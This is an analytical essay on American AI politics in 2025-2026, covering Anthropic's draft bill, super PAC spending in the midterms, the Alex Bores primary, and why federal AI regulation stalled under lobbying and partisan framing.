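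Anthropic's draft bill would also have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who replied that preemption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and promised to revise that part. The draft looks like an ordinary company's attempt to get rules it can accept, and some of the strongest objections came from people who wanted tougher rules.

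Amodei's November position was less convenient for his company. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. His position on lawsuits answers a good point in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which pointed out that his September essay left out product liability. Unlike the cost of an audit, liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would fall more heavily on Anthropic than on a start-up. A company that wanted federal rules to shield it would be unlikely to accept both lawsuits and stricter state laws, although Amodei knew that Congress might not give him everything he asked for.

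Sacks had made a different objection in September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, because their two companies led the field and needed nobody's permission. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which shows that a company can do something on its own. But Sacks also suggested that the two men agree not to build superintelligence, while mocking their request for relief from antitrust law. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* takes his side, but acknowledges that competitors who discuss how fast each will move face a legal problem under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels.

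Other politicians thought Amodei was asking for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed nothing.

But the two parties were still working together on some of the strictest proposals. Before the midterm elections, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill to let the government block unsafe models, with a right to appeal in court. Cruz had blamed left-wing groups for the moratorium's defeat a year earlier. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the homeland security secretary shut down AI products.

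### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future, the largest one on the industry's side, started in August 2025. Its main donors were Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that used a huge fund in 2024 to punish its opponents and reward allies in both parties.

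Leading the Future has a Democratic arm and a Republican one, and it wants a single national framework instead of state laws. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the group backed several Trump-endorsed candidates. It also supported Obernolte in the 2 June primary, two days before he and Trahan published their draft with mandatory audits. Backing him would be odd for a group that mainly aimed to defeat doomers, but less odd for one that wanted to preempt state laws.

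Its chief rival, Public First, wants stricter rules and is led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that half the money raised by Public First's political arm came from Anthropic. AI companies therefore funded both sides of the argument.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and that 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. It reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and won at least 41 of its 48 races. These success rates, 59 per cent and at least 85 per cent, are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future mostly chose candidates in safe seats, who were likely to win anyway.

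### Alex Bores's primary

Leading the Future's clearest target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a safely Democratic part of Manhattan. He lost the June 2026 primary to Micah Lasher, who had 39 per cent to Bores's 35 with most votes counted.

The industry's group, Leading the Future, attacked Alex Bores with criticisms aimed at a left-wing audience rather than for exaggerating the dangers of AI. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that the group's advertisements criticised him for having worked at Palantir, taking donations from its employees, and receiving support from rival super PACs. The attacks were rather cynical, since one of the group's donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. The group presumably thought Democratic voters would mind a link to Palantir more than a fear of AI.

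Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, but groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million to help him. Lasher also had endorsements from New York's governor and the retiring congressman, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million on his behalf. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 per cent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 per cent on the day before the vote, so the attacks may even have helped him by making him better known.

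Lasher supported a national moratorium on data centres, and in his victory speech he promised not to take direction from either set of AI donors. The primary is therefore weak evidence that voters reject warnings about AI, or that the industry can get the Congress it wants by spending money on campaigns.

Leading the Future also lost some of its support because of the victory. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again.

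### The midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and many of them had campaigned against technology companies. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who appealed to voters' unease about data centres. One of them, Sherrod Brown of Ohio, won back a seat in the Senate. Fairshake had spent more than $40 million to remove him in 2024, in the campaign that Leading the Future hoped to imitate.

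The industry's riskier campaign spending went badly. Republican senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points, even though two AI-linked committees had spent $4.8 million on the race. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* lists two other Republicans who lost, in Montana and North Carolina, after each had received over $500,000. Two architects of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

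Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had not resonated with voters. The exit polls suggest she may be right. Two thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites a finding that 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Forty-three cities also voted to restrict data centres.

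But people who already planned to vote Democratic may have added AI to their reasons, and Republicans lost in many places for reasons unrelated to technology. UA.News mentions that several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. If Republicans on both sides of the argument about AI lost, their party probably mattered more than their views on it. A better test would compare places where companies planned data centres with similar places where they did not, and measure whether the Republican vote share fell more in the first group.

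Some Republicans had already moved away from Trump on AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. In Georgia, the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff used his victory speech to mock technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning of human extinction. He was attacking the industry, but he also repeated its warning.

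The parties may now divide more sharply. Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models, and Lieu has promised hearings. Four days after the vote, Sacks predicted that Democrats would create a federal department of AI and use it to build "a surveillance and censorship state". Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming Democratic senator from Michigan, campaigned for an AI safety agency that could inspect laboratories and block releases, but Sacks added the claim about censorship.

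### Why federal rules are still weak

A minority can stop almost any federal law. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. Opponents of AI regulation can therefore block a bill without convincing the public if they have 41 senators, or the president and more than a third of either chamber.

The partisan framing of AI risk could help them hold such a minority together, but it cannot be the main reason Congress has passed so little. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law before Trump took office, and it also rejected the moratorium that Sacks wanted. The disputes over preemption were mainly about states' rights, child safety and "woke" AI. In the best-documented cases, the opponents of safety rules did not need the word "doomer". The framing probably had more influence on a few people in the White House. Trump had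 heard for more than a year that people who ask for AI rules are political enemies or want a cartel, which must have made it easier to refuse them.

Industry lobbying is a better-supported explanation. After Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk spoke to Trump, he declined to set up Hassabis's standards body. They may not have changed his mind, since he already disliked regulation. The industry was also divided, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted some form of oversight by then. Microsoft and Meta could not save the moratorium in 2025 either. Companies seem to be much better at stopping a rule than at getting one passed, especially when their chief executives have direct access to the President.

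Trump constantly makes the argument about China and appears to believe it. But he also said in September that America was "leading by a lot", and a large lead ought to leave room for safety tests that take a few weeks. Bessent and Wiles wanted more scrutiny even though they served the same President and faced the same rival. Competition with China may explain why the administration rejects a long pause, but it is a poor explanation for rejecting short, compulsory reviews.

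Divisions inside the administration explain its sudden reversals, such as Trump dropping an order in May and signing a weaker version in June, but not why the side that wanted fewer rules usually won. Some White House aides also had to learn about AI as they went along. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, that governments often do not know what questions to ask. This makes them depend on companies that disagree with one another.

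The best explanation for the White House's decisions is lobbying of a president who was already inclined to agree. Notes of Sacks's call with Trump in May would be a good test of whether the framing mattered. If Sacks talked about delays and China, the order might have failed under any label, but if he said the reviews were a project of Democrats and effective altruists, the framing helped defeat it.

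In Congress, the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating could provide another test of whether the framing changes votes. Suppose Republican senators who supported a draft in August vote against the same text in 2027. If most of them received industry money after August, and those who didn't receive any mostly still support the bill, lobbying is the more likely cause. If senators with and without such money abandon the bill at the same rate, and say it has become a Democratic cause, the framing is the more likely cause. Senators who left because they were worried about China should be willing to support the bill again if it were set to expire once Chinese models caught up.

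Researchers could also study state legislatures: if Republican legislators in a state such as Utah reintroduced a safety bill they had proposed before September 2026, researchers could compare support for it before and after the President's posts. The White House was already pressing them to drop such bills in February, so the comparison would have to separate the effect of calling AI risk a hoax from the effect of a direct threat to a state's funding.
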